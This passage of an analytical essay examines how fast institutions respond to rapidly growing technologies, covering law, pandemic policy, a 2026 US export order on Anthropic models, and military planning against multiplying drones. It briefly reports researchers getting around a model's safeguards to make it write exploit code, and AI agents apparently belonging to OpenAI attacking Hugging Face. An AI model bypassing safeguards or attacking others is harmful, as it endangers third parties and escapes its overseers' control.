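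The title also overstates the paper's argument. Liu calls governance lag the central risk because it affects whether anyone detects and reduces the other harms in time. He does not argue that it will always do more damage than job losses. He also writes that governance lag "does not imply a regulatory vacuum". Laws on machine safety, employment and competition already apply to robots, though no single authority connects them.

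### Whether existing law is slow too

In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), the Australian legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses separates four problems that people often lump together as law failing to keep up. A new technology may need special rules, it may be unclear how old rules apply to it, old rules may cover too much or too little, or they may have lost their purpose. Where none of these problems arises, the old law applies. If a delivery robot knocks someone over because its owner neglected the brakes, for example, a court can apply the ordinary law of negligence.

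In *Does Technology Drive Law?* (2018), Meg Leta Jones objects to the idea that technology develops on its own and law races to catch up. Laws and court decisions also influence which technologies people build.

Early responses to ChatGPT support the critics. In March 2023, four months after its release, Italy's data-protection authority used a privacy law that the EU had adopted in 2016 to order OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. In June, a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge applied an old rule that requires lawyers to check what they file. Neither response needed a new law, though both dealt with harms that the old rules already described.

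The EU's new ban on sexual images covers conduct that may already be a crime, according to the amending law, but it gives regulators another way to act. Under existing criminal law, prosecutors would have to find each person who made or shared an image. The ban also applies to companies that sell a system designed to make such images, or one that lacks reasonable safeguards against making them. There are far fewer of these companies than users, so regulators may be able to limit the images by policing the companies.

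Existing law is weakest when cases multiply. Courts mostly act after someone has suffered harm, and they hear cases one at a time. Suppose, with invented figures, that one delivery robot in ten causes a lawsuit each year, and that a town's court can hear 300 such cases a year. With 1,600 robots, there are 160 cases, and the court can hear them all. If the number of robots doubles every six months, a year later there will be 6,400 robots and 640 cases a year, more than twice what the court can hear, even if the law is clear. A victim suing for negligence must also identify who was at fault, which is harder when a robot's body, software and AI model come from different companies.

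Some of the delay is also deliberate. Legislators gave companies time to comply with the AI Act and the AI Office a year of discussions before it could impose fines. CFG complains that regulation is too slow, but it also warns that the AI Act may be premature and could commit the EU to rules that don't suit the way AI develops. Both complaints can be fair, because a law can arrive too late for one risk and too early for another. Deliberate delay still adds to the response time, and the technology grows as much during it as during any other delay.

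Institutions are therefore slow mainly when they have to pass new statutes and put them into practice. If the number of machines doubles every six months, a plan made for three times the present number will be outgrown in nine and a half months. Italy's order took four months, so it would have been in time, and emergency orders can be faster. The EU's amendment would also have been in time, with six weeks to spare, but only if officials had proposed it as soon as the growth began and it had taken no time to carry out. New York's law, which took 22 months from bill to effect, would have come a year too late. If the number of machines doubled every eight years instead, the plan would last more than twelve years, and even the AI Act would have been in time.

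## What emergencies show about institutional speed

The EU took 39 months to turn its AI Act from a proposal into a law in force. In March 2020, the US Congress responded to Covid-19 by passing a law worth about $2.2 trillion in little more than a week. Such emergencies are the strongest evidence against premise 2, because they show ordinary institutions working many times faster than usual. But institutions save most of that time in deciding and authorising, and a government can't start deciding until it has noticed that something is wrong.

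### The pandemic year

On 31 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, reported a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases. China locked down the city on 23 January 2020, and a week later the World Health Organization (WHO) declared an international emergency. Italy announced a national lockdown on 9 March and Britain on 23 March.

Republican leaders in the US Senate introduced the CARES Act on 19 March, and President Trump signed it on 27 March. It paid for loans to firms, higher unemployment benefits and cheques for most households. The tax authority already had many people's bank details, so it could send the first payments about two weeks after he signed it.

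On 15 May 2020, the US government announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. Companies normally finish trials before they start large-scale production. The programme paid several of them to do both at once, accepting that the doses would be worthless if a trial failed. Regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months after the announcement. Its makers, Pfizer and BioNTech, had not taken the programme's money for development, but the government had ordered 100 million doses before the trial results were known.

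The CARES Act took eight days from introduction to signature, but Trump signed it 57 days after the WHO's declaration. Most of those 57 days went to noticing the threat and deciding how to respond. If cases doubled every three days, as Pellis and colleagues estimated for Europe, they would have multiplied about sixfold in the eight days Congress worked on the bill, and about 25-fold in the two weeks between the Italian and British announcements.

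### Warnings that institutions did not use

*Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff*, a 2020 blog post, uses the pandemic to argue that extra time may not help institutions much in a "slow takeoff", in which AI transforms the economy gradually. It uses AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition, under which takeoff is slow if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years would still require growth of about 19% a year, far above today's rate. The slower versions of Binder's model, where the first doubling takes about four years, would roughly count as slow.

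In a slow takeoff, institutions should be able to learn from problems with earlier systems, act on warning signs, and agree in time that the danger is serious. According to the post, the pandemic offered the same three opportunities, and most institutions wasted them.

Governments had experience of SARS, a related disease, but its lessons applied poorly to COVID-19, partly because people without symptoms could spread the new virus. Western countries had at least a month's warning while the disease spread in China. Most did not use it to stock up on protective equipment or expand testing, although experts had warned of such an outbreak for years. As late as March 2020, people were still dismissing the virus as "just like the flu". Anyone who wanted to act in time had to act before others agreed on the threat, and risked seeming to overreact.

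The post predicts something similar with AI, where the danger is less tangible than a disease. People may keep deciding that each new ability is not real AI, so they might not agree about the danger until it is too late. The post concludes that a slow takeoff may not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improve. It calls this analysis "fairly speculative".

A later commenter on the post agrees with the argument and adds more failures. For example, Britain delayed a lockdown against the Alpha variant because politicians did not want to cancel Christmas, and several countries answered the Omicron variant with travel bans when it was already spreading inside their borders. But the commenter also says that governments generally acted faster against Omicron than against the original virus. Institutions may improve with practice, at least when a new warning resembles an old one. Smaller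 AI accidents could give them that practice.

Governments also differed widely. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a study for the London policy institute Chatham House, points out that New Zealand controlled transmission early on. All governments had much the same warning, so the failure of most of them was not inevitable.

Another objection is that AI would grow much more slowly than the virus did. In a month, a virus that doubles every three days multiplies about a thousandfold, while the possible AI population, the fastest-growing quantity in the software figures, would grow by about 30%. A government that hesitated over AI for as long as Western governments hesitated over the virus would therefore lose much less ground. But this holds only if the hesitation lasts for weeks. If, as the post warns, people never agree that a danger is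 real until it has done its damage, slower growth would only make them wait longer before responding.

### An AI model withdrawn within three days

The fastest government response to an AI model so far came in June 2026. On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same model. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to find and repair weaknesses in software. Anthropic considered Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting such weaknesses than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

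Researchers at Amazon got around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly told federal officials about the research, according to Gizmodo's *Feds' Legal Basis for Ban on Anthropic's Most Powerful Models*.

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to get a licence before any "foreign person", wherever located, could use either model. News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter, which also covered "deemed" exports. Under US rules, giving a foreigner inside the country access to controlled technology can count as exporting it, so the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Gizmodo reports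 that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

The company and the government then held daily talks, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of trusted organisations to use Mythos 5 again, and the permission covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

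In exchange, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious use, and to help write standards for later models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier stops the technique from the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

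The four stages of the response took three days in total. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by about 2% in three days. The government could move so quickly because it already had the necessary powers and staff. The Export Control Reform Act dates from 2018, and officials can use an "is informed" letter to impose a licence requirement on a single company.

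Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the bureau responsible for export controls, told Congress that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No other agencies carried out a review, according to S&P Global (2026). The Commerce Department's own centre for testing AI models had worked with Anthropic before.

Anthropic also controlled access to both models, so one letter was enough to stop all use of them, even though Fable 5 had hundreds of millions of customers, according to the company.

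### Whether the order was a good one

The letter cited laws that allow controls on civilian technology that foreign military intelligence services could use. *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos' Over Concerns of Misuse* (Kim, 2026) cites a Reuters report of concern about military intelligence officials in countries such as China and Russia. But News Times notes that Lutnick did not explain why these two models needed restrictions. Anthropic learned of the suspected loophole only verbally.

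Anthropic obeyed the order but disputed its basis. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the vulnerabilities as minor, simple and already known. It argues that no provider can make a model completely resistant to such tricks, so applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. After more tests, Anthropic reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an attack.

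If Anthropic is right, the order was a poor way to contain the danger, however fast it was, because an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with Kimi K2.7, which the letter to Anthropic did not affect.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion, and it ran the comparison itself. Some outsiders agreed, though. Dozens of cybersecurity experts signed an open letter calling on the government to "Free Fable", according to CyberScoop. Kessler said that the decision rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call", but that general assurance doesn't allow outsiders to judge the evaluation. He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had raised concerns with the White House.

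The order also affected many people unconnected to the suspected danger. It was aimed at foreigners, but Americans lost access too. So did organisations using Mythos 5 for defence, and the loss weakened the cyber capabilities of US allies, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lawyers doubted whether the rules fitted the case at all. A blog essay in the Harvard Law Review explains that it is unsettled whether a provider has "exported" anything when someone abroad sends a question to a model on an American server and gets an answer. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown called the extension of export controls to AI models and access to them unprecedented.

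Defenders of the order can point out that officials had only days to judge a new model with unusual abilities, and that they could undo their decision if it proved wrong, which they did within 18 days. This is close to Collingridge's idea of a corrigible decision. A law with the same flaw might have lasted for years. But corrections came quickly here partly because Anthropic was large, expert and well connected, and a smaller company might not have got daily talks.

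Members of Congress were more worried about the method than the speed. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies, without transparent rules that apply to everyone. Senator Mark Warner asked whether hostility towards Anthropic, rather than an objective security concern, had motivated the order. An official who can act alone within hours can also act for bad reasons, and the reviews that slow other decisions are meant partly to prevent that.

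The order also affected other companies. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme in which developers can give the government access to a model up to 30 days before release. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the scheme. Later in June, OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and at first gave it only to vetted partners, according to CNA. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

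### When nobody tells the government

In the Fable 5 case, officials heard about the suspected problem within three days of the release, but they can't count on always hearing so quickly. On 18 June 2026, there was unauthorised access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government learned of it on 10 September, 84 days later.

In another case that summer, the victim of an attack by AI agents knew about it before the agents' owner did. The agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, from 11 to 13 July, and the company disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Until then, a government that wanted to stop the agents would not have known which company to contact.

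| Case | Starting point | Later event | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Release, 9 June 2026 | US order, 12 June | 3 |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses it, 16 July | 5 |
| Hugging Face | Attack begins, 11 July 2026 | OpenAI links it to its own agents, 20 July | 9 |
| CARES Act | WHO declares an emergency, 30 January 2020 | President signs the law, 27 March | 57 |
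| Medicare portal | Access, 18 June 2026 | Government learns of it, 10 September | 84 |

The rows measure different things, since two end with a government acting and the others with somebody finding out. Still, they show that issuing an order quickly helps little when the report arrives late. If the Australian government had acted three days after it heard about the portal, the whole response would have taken 87 days, including 84 days of observational lag. Halving the time needed to issue the order would have saved only a day and a half. An ability that doubles every 3.6 months would have grown by nearly three-quarters in those 87 days.

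A duty to report, such as the 72-hour rule in New York's RAISE Act, could save much more time, but it helps only once a developer knows that something has happened. Going by the dates in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI did not make the connection until a week after the attack had ended.

### What has to exist before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues think binding international rules on AI are currently close to impossible because the United States and China both put national advantage first. A crisis might change that. To learn when crises lead to effective action, they compare the financial crisis of 2007–08, the WannaCry worm and COVID-19. They conclude that governments do best when they can use existing institutions, technical expertise and monitoring.

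The financial crisis fits this conclusion well. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed on 15 September 2008, and by 3 October the US Congress had authorised a $700 billion rescue fund. Central banks and finance ministries already had expert staff and emergency powers, and economists understood how a failing bank endangers others. All the major economies were in trouble at once, so they had similar reasons to cooperate.

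Congress authorised the bank rescue 18 days after Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, but the new rules for American banks, the Dodd-Frank Act, did not become law until July 2010, 22 months after the collapse. An emergency can make a government spend money or issue orders quickly without making it much faster at writing detailed rules. A fast response can also be unfair. Wilkinson and colleagues point out that many of the poorer countries hurt by the crisis had little say in the international rules that followed.

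WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Britain had recently set up a National Cyber Security Centre, whose technical reputation allowed it to coordinate the response. Experts in companies and government shared information informally, which probably helped them respond faster. But some hospital organisations shut down their own systems as a precaution because central advice had not come early enough.

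Microsoft had also released a patch for the weakness in March 2017, two months before the attack, but many organisations had not installed it despite being warned. Britain reorganised its cyber defences afterwards, but Wilkinson and colleagues find that the attack changed little internationally because no international body had authority over such attacks or a procedure ready for them.

COVID-19 fits Wilkinson and colleagues' conclusion less well. The WHO had existed since 1948, had experts and monitoring, and declared an emergency in January 2020. Governments still acted separately. The official death count is more than 7 million, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 to 36 million. An expert institution is not enough if governments don't have to follow its advice and see little reason to. The researchers allow for this by listing other conditions, including legitimate authority and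 shared incentives. But with four conditions and three cases, it is hard to tell which condition made the difference.

The Fable 5 order met most of these conditions. Officials had a legal power they could use at once, a testing centre and a single company to deal with. An emergency involving robots might meet far fewer. As Liu found, no single authority connects the laws that apply to robots. A government would have to send its first letter to dozens of firms in several countries, some of them outside its jurisdiction. A robot that runs its own software may also keep working when its maker's servers are off.

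### The cases people remember

Examples of fast government action tend to come from a short list, such as wartime mobilisation, the 2008 bank rescues and the pandemic vaccines. These examples prove that institutions can move fast, but they are a poor guide to how often that happens. Suppose, with invented figures, that governments respond quickly to five of 20 emergencies. If people later remember four of the quick responses but only three of the 15 slow ones, more than half of the responses they remember were quick, compared with a quarter of all responses.

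The Chernobyl disaster alone would give far too optimistic a picture of how institutions respond to nuclear accidents. It happened in April 1986 and led to two binding international conventions within five months, partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency gave the two sides in the Cold War somewhere to negotiate. But the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 had produced no treaty, and the Fukushima disaster of 2011 led only to a non-binding plan.

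The speed of the bureau behind the Fable 5 order also depended on what its leaders cared about. In July 2026, a Republican congressman, Bill Huizenga, asked Kessler why the bureau had not acted on a letter from October 2025, in which four committee chairmen had identified high-risk sectors such as chip-making equipment. The bureau had also added no organisation to its export blacklist since that October. S&P Global cites an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, which found that this was the longest gap since 2008. The bureau had spent about nine months on the letter without a result, though it had taken three days over another matter.

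Successful responses can also be overlooked, because a prevented disaster leaves little to remember. Health authorities contained SARS within months in 2003, but that outbreak is much less famous than COVID-19, which governments failed to stop. Without a full list of emergencies, including the ones that came to nothing, nobody can say how often institutions respond in time. Past emergencies show that institutions are not always slow, but planners can't assume that the next response will be fast.

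Speed also has to be worth the mistakes it causes. With another week, officials could test more, consult other agencies and write a narrower order. If a virus doubles every three days, cases would multiply about fivefold in that week, so it may be better to act immediately on a rough decision. An ability that doubles every 3.6 months grows less than 5% in a week. If model ability were all that mattered, the Commerce Department could have spent the week checking whether other models could do what Fable 5 did, with little loss.

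Besides the growth in AI ability, officials on 12 June had to consider that the technique for getting around the safeguards might spread. If it was dangerous and became public, many attackers could copy it within days. The value of a fast order would then depend on how quickly the technique spread, which officials may have had no way to measure before deciding.

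## Whether a campaign plan can expire before it is carried out

Armed forces try to make many of their decisions before an emergency begins. A staff with a finished plan can act as soon as its government gives the order, much as American officials could use an existing legal power against Fable 5. But the plan depends on assumptions about the enemy that may be years old by then.

### How American staffs write and review plans

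American military staffs follow much the same steps for every plan. They study their orders, work out what the mission requires, draft several courses of action, test them against what the enemy might do, get the commander's approval for one, and write it out in detail. According to the *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which condenses the US armed forces' manual on joint planning, staffs have little time for this in a crisis, but otherwise prepare campaign and contingency plans on a timeline that external events generally do not drive. An enemy could therefore double its drone force without causing the staff to plan any faster.

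That timeline used to be up to 24 months. Robert Klein, a war planner on the Joint Staff, describes one result in *Adaptive Planning* (2007). In November 2001, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld asked to see the plan for invading Iraq. The Pentagon had only one, which it had approved in 1996 and updated in 1998. It essentially repeated the 1991 Gulf War, with 500,000 troops and a months-long build-up. Updating it again took about 16 months, according to the U.S. Army's *All According to Plan*.

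Klein compares it with the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for a war against both France and Russia. German planners assumed that their army could mobilise first and tied the plan to precise railway timetables. In 1914 this left political leaders with one option and little time to negotiate. Both plans failed because they provided for only one course of events, not because weapons had multiplied.

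In December 2005, Rumsfeld approved a reform called Adaptive Planning. The secretary would meet commanders while they were still writing, so that he could question an assumption before they built a whole plan on it. Plans would include branches, which are alternatives in case events don't go as expected, and sequels, which cover what to do after a success or a failure. Planners would get alerts when an important condition changed, and would review the top-priority plans at least every six months.

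The reform later faltered. Dunkin (2017), in *Where Rumsfeld Got It Right*, reports that the number of plans needing review kept growing while the secretary chaired fewer of the reviews. Planners felt overwhelmed and blamed the time the reviews took. In January 2016, the Pentagon told commanders to continue planning without the reviews. By 2021 it had brought back a strict review process.

If an enemy's drones doubled in number every year, they would quadruple during the old 24-month cycle and grow about 2.5-fold during the 16-month rewrite of the Iraq plan. Between two six-monthly reviews, they would grow by only 41%. In principle, a staff that actually held those reviews could cope with fairly fast growth.

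### Assumptions that drones can overturn

Planners have to estimate how many weapons the enemy will have, and a mistake can cost more than its size suggests. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, explains why with two models of combat. The first comes from Frederick Lanchester, who worked during the First World War on battles in which both sides fire continuously. If A and B are the sizes of two forces that aim at each other, then

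dA/dt = −bB and dB/dt = −aA,

where a and b measure how quickly one member of each force knocks out enemies. Under these equations, fighting power rises with the square of numbers. A force of 200 that meets an equally well-armed force of 100 can destroy it and still have about 173 left.

Drones and missiles fit a second model better, which the US naval officer Wayne Hughes developed for ships that fire missiles in salvos. Defenders can shoot down part of a salvo, so the damage depends on how many weapons get through. Suppose, with invented figures, that an air base can stop 80 drones at once. If the enemy sends 100, 20 get through. If it sends 200, 120 get through, six times as many. A staff that misses one doubling in the number of enemy drones could therefore find that a defence it thought nearly adequate is far from it.

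Expected losses change too. By Davis's figures, one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers through an on-board camera. Even if only one drone in ten hits, the same money buys 13 hits. These drones reportedly caused half of Russia's T-90 tank losses. Troops who gather for an attack are easy to find and hit, so Davis advises them to stay dispersed, come together briefly to take an objective, and scatter again. A staff that allowed three days to assemble a division near the front would have to revise both its timetable and its casualty estimate.

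AI can also strain supply, because finding targets faster uses up ammunition faster without speeding up missile production. According to Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), AI tools made it possible to plan and execute more than 13,000 strikes in Iran in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Distance from the front no longer makes a base safe. Peter Layton, an Australian defence analyst, wrote in 2023 about a swarm of cardboard drones that attacked a Russian airbase and may have destroyed several fast jets. The US Air Force had planned to protect its aircraft by spreading them out and controlling the air, rather than building hardened shelters. An opinion piece in DefenseScoop argues that attacks in Ukraine and on American bases in the Middle East show this was a costly mistake.

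The last assumption is about how long commanders have to decide. The same piece criticises American staffs for keeping 72-hour targeting cycles when Ukraine can find and strike a target in minutes. In a story on the Modern War Institute's website, commanders decide in seconds and robots receive new software every two weeks, about 52 times in a 24-month planning cycle. The story is fiction, written by two employees of Scale AI, which sells to governments, so it illustrates the assumption but provides no evidence about real battles.

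### Two arguments from 2026

Lorin Selby, a retired admiral, argues in *DefenseScoop* that most plans reflect the world of five to ten years ago. He thinks officers keep quiet about this because nobody gets promoted for declaring a plan obsolete.

Selby wants staffs to rewrite their plans from first principles, with autonomous systems at the centre. He also wants the services to move large sums out of older programmes, rewrite their doctrine, and give authority to people who predicted the change. Companies that build autonomous systems, including those he now works with, would benefit from the shift in spending. This is a reason to look for independent evidence, though it does not make him wrong.

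Selby also writes that the military largely ignored "hedge strategists" like him, who wanted many cheap, autonomous weapons alongside a few expensive ones. *What’s Plan B?* (Blank, 2022) set out Selby's ideas for such a strategy while Selby still ran naval research. By February 2026, the U.S. Navy had a Hedge Strategy that included autonomous systems for denying an enemy the use of the sea. The Navy therefore adopted at least the language of the idea within about four years, though writing a strategy is much easier than building a fleet.

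If weapons change as fast as Selby believes, a plan written from first principles in 2026 may be obsolete by 2028, so one thorough rewrite would help much less than frequent revision.

In the Small Wars Journal essay, James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, predicts that after 2030 AI will run at least the decisive early battles of a war, and that any country that insists on human control will lose. In his scenario, AI agents attack the enemy's networks in the first seconds. Thousands of swarms, each with thousands of drones, then scout the battlefield, and many are destroyed while reporting what hit them. Millions more drones follow to attack. If a swarm of 10,000 loses 1,000 drones at its first target, an AI agent reassigns the rest. The software rewrites itself during the fighting, based on what worked.

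Officers would contribute before the war by writing the "commander's intent", the last order people would give. It might run to tens of thousands of pages and would set out what the machines should achieve and never do. Lacey wants staffs to keep updating it in peacetime, since nobody would have time to correct it once fighting began. A plan would therefore matter more in such a war than it does now, and an outdated assumption in it would do more harm.

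Lacey claims only that the scenario is plausible. It depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that does every cognitive task at least as well as people. His evidence about present systems, such as the strikes in Iran, shows that AI can speed up targeting, but not that an army loses if it keeps people in control. He also admits that AGI might be brittle in situations unlike its training, which is a good reason to want someone who can overrule it.

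His dates are no more reliable. He doubles the longest forecast he cites to get 2035, then places that year within the Pentagon's next five-year budget cycle, which will end several years earlier. He concedes that AGI may never arrive, but then says a version for warfare is inevitable and could arrive "before Christmas".

### What Ukraine's drones show

Ukraine provides better evidence, because both armies there have had to fight while drones multiplied. Ukrainian factories made thousands of drones in 2022. In December 2023, President Volodymyr Zelensky promised a million for the following year, and officials later reported about 2.2 million. Davis puts production at four million a year at the end of 2025. Lacey puts it at eight million in August 2026 and reports that Ukraine aims to double that within a year.

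Some officials behind these figures report what factories could make with enough money, and others report what factories delivered. Davis writes that Ukraine "can afford" four million, which sounds more like capacity than output. But this difference does not change the growth rate much. Growth from 2.2 million in 2024 to eight million in 2026 means doubling about every 13 months. If factories made only six million in 2026, the doubling time was about 17 months.

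Drone totals also mix very different machines, so a planner needs a separate count for each kind. According to National Security Journal's *The U.S. Military Is Preparing to Fight the Last War*, Russia makes 400 Shahed-type drones a day, or about 146,000 a year. That is under 2% of Lacey's figure for Ukraine, but a Shahed can fly hundreds of kilometres with a large warhead, while many of Ukraine's drones weigh less than a kilogram and operate near the front.

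The number of drones an army has on a given day depends on how long they last as well as on yearly output. If an average drone lasts a month before it is lost, an army that receives eight million a year has about 670,000 at any time. Doubling output would double that stock only if the enemy did not start destroying drones faster.

Each side keeps finding ways to defeat the other's drones. Davis compares this to the race in *Through the Looking-Glass*, where the Red Queen tells Alice that she must run as hard as she can to stay in the same place. Jammers broke the radio link between pilots and drones, so engineers built drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, and others whose software steers the last stretch to the target. Changes like these can make a plan obsolete even if the number of drones does not grow. A good new jammer may also make a large stock of older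 drones nearly useless overnight.

The war also changed how Ukraine buys and commands drones. In 2024 it made unmanned systems a separate branch of its armed forces. Front-line units can choose drones from an online market run by Brave1, a government technology programme. They earn points to spend there by proving they hit enemy targets. More than 100 Ukrainian companies are training AI models on combat data, according to National Security Journal. Ukraine's institutions have adapted far faster than a two-year planning cycle would allow, though they did so under the pressure of an invasion and amid terrible losses.

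The war in Ukraine counts against Lacey's argument in one respect. The number of drones has grown several hundredfold since 2022, but neither side has won a quick victory with them, and the war was in its fifth year in 2026. Lacey could reply that neither army has AGI. Even so, the war shows that large numbers of drones can make attacks harder for both sides, so a plan for a long defence might stay valid longer than a plan for a rapid advance.

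### Replicator and the year of tooling up

The United States tried to build up its own stock of drones with a programme called Replicator. In August 2023, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks promised "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, cheap enough for commanders to risk in battle. Layton compared the moment to the 1906 launch of HMS *Dreadnought*, the British battleship that made existing battleships obsolete.

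According to press reports, Replicator had delivered hundreds of drones by its deadline in August 2025. Ukraine, at eight million a year, makes almost 22,000 a day, though the comparison is loose because Replicator bought more capable machines than FPV drones. The programme's record supports the view that American procurement is slow. It also shows the risk of treating an announcement as a forecast, since a foreign military staff that believed Hicks's timetable would have prepared for several times more drones than arrived.

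Factories need time before they can produce weapons in quantity. William Knudsen, who helped direct American production in the Second World War, said that the country needed the first year for tooling up and the second for production, after which it could "write its own ticket" (quoted in May, 2019, *Industrial Age Capacity at Information Age Speed*). American factories made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 86,000 in 1943, doubling output roughly every nine months. In 1944, output rose only to about 96,000.

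Lacey thinks American industry could make hundreds of millions of drones "once geared for war". Judging by Knudsen's timetable, that shift would take about a year. May, an Air Force major, doubts that the United States would have that year in a war against another great power. It did much of its tooling up for World War II before entering the war. He proposes equipping the armed forces with robotic factories and 3D printers that can switch quickly between products, but he doesn't expect the technology to be ready until about 2040.

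An enemy also needs time to equip its factories, which gives planners a chance to notice the buildup. They could easily miss it if they count only finished drones, because factories spend the first year installing machines and training workers, and output hardly changes until the second. Orders for machine tools would show the buildup sooner, as they would for robot factories.

### A two-year plan against drones that double every year

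Suppose a staff starts writing a plan today for a year-long campaign that will begin in 24 months. The enemy has 10,000 drones, and their number doubles every 12 months. At that rate, there will be 40,000 on the first day of the campaign and 80,000 on the last. To be safe, the staff always prepares for twice the number it expects on the first day.

The table shows the month in which the enemy has more drones than the staff has prepared for. The last column gives that month if the number of drones doubles every six months and the staff does not know this at the start. All the figures are invented.

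| How the staff plans | Drones double every 12 months | Drones double every 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Expects no growth, never recounts | Month 12 | Month 6 |
| Expects no growth, recounts in month 12 | Month 24 | Month 18 |
| Expects yearly doubling, never recounts | Month 36 | Month 18 |
| Expects yearly doubling, recounts in month 12 and corrects the growth rate | Month 36 | Month 30 |

If a staff ignores growth in the number of drones, its plan is obsolete a year before the campaign begins. If it recounts the drones halfway to the start, it finds 20,000 and prepares for 40,000, but the number reaches 40,000 on the first day. A plan based on a correct forecast lasts the whole campaign without a recount. But if the drones multiply faster than forecast, that plan is obsolete six months before the campaign begins, and only a staff that both forecasts and recounts is ready on the first day.

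A later recount is more current but leaves less time to buy equipment. If the staff that expects no growth waited until month 18, it would find about 28,000 drones and prepare for 57,000, which would be enough until month 30. But it would have only six months to buy equipment before the campaign began, and if manufacturers needed a year to tool up, the equipment would arrive six months late. In the last row of the table, the staff has to raise its preparations from 80,000 drones to 320,000 within a year, and it may not be able to.

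Forecasting growth can also waste money. If the enemy's stock stayed at 10,000, the staff that expected yearly doubling would have paid for defences against 80,000. A branch in the plan could reduce this waste. The staff could buy defences against 20,000, arrange an option to buy more from manufacturers, and use the option if a count of the enemy's stock passed 15,000. In the table's first case, the stock would pass 15,000 in month seven, leaving 17 months to build.

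### What lasts longer than the numbers

Many officers would tell Selby that plans always change. Army Times' *The US military measures readiness. What about adaptability?* (2026) repeats the old rule that no plan survives first contact unchanged. It reports that defence experts therefore value judgement, initiative and adaptability, but find them hard to define and measure. An army can count its ready tanks, but it may learn only in a war whether its officers can cope with four times as many drones as they expected.

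Writing branches in advance is a more concrete answer, but planners told Dunkin that they lacked the time to produce a wide range of plans with branches and sequels. AI planning tools might ease that shortage. A branch also has to anticipate the right surprise. A branch written for more drones of a known kind might not help against the first drones that jammers cannot stop.

Planning is useful even when the plan is wrong. Staff officers who have planned an invasion know which ports can take heavy ships, how much fuel a division burns, and which allies must agree before aircraft can use their bases. They can reuse most of this when they have to rewrite the plan in a hurry.

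Geography hardly changes, and it limits how far the lessons of Ukraine apply elsewhere. Selby extends them to Taiwan, but the Taiwan Strait is about 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Most FPV drones could not cross it unless a ship or larger aircraft carried them, so the millions that matter in eastern Ukraine might matter much less there than a few thousand long-range drones. Lacey agrees that drones would not remove the need for soldiers on the ground, because an army has to occupy land to hold it.

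Political aims are too unstable for this reply to hold. Dunkin counts four major revisions of American objectives in Iraq in about two years. The United States invaded in March 2003 to disarm the country, end its support for terrorism and free its people. Two months later, the aims included keeping order and rebuilding the government. Commanders then had to fight an insurgency and train Iraqi forces, and in 2005 a new national strategy made a stable, democratic Iraq the goal. These changes had nothing to do with the number of weapons, and a plan that took 24 months to write would have missed most of them.

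A campaign plan could also fail because the other country's economy had grown faster. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the output. At today's growth of around 3% a year, the same lead gives only about 6% more output. If both countries' economies doubled every year and they used the same share of output to build equally good weapons, the country with the two-year lead would have four times as many weapons and, in Lanchester's model, 16 times the fighting power.

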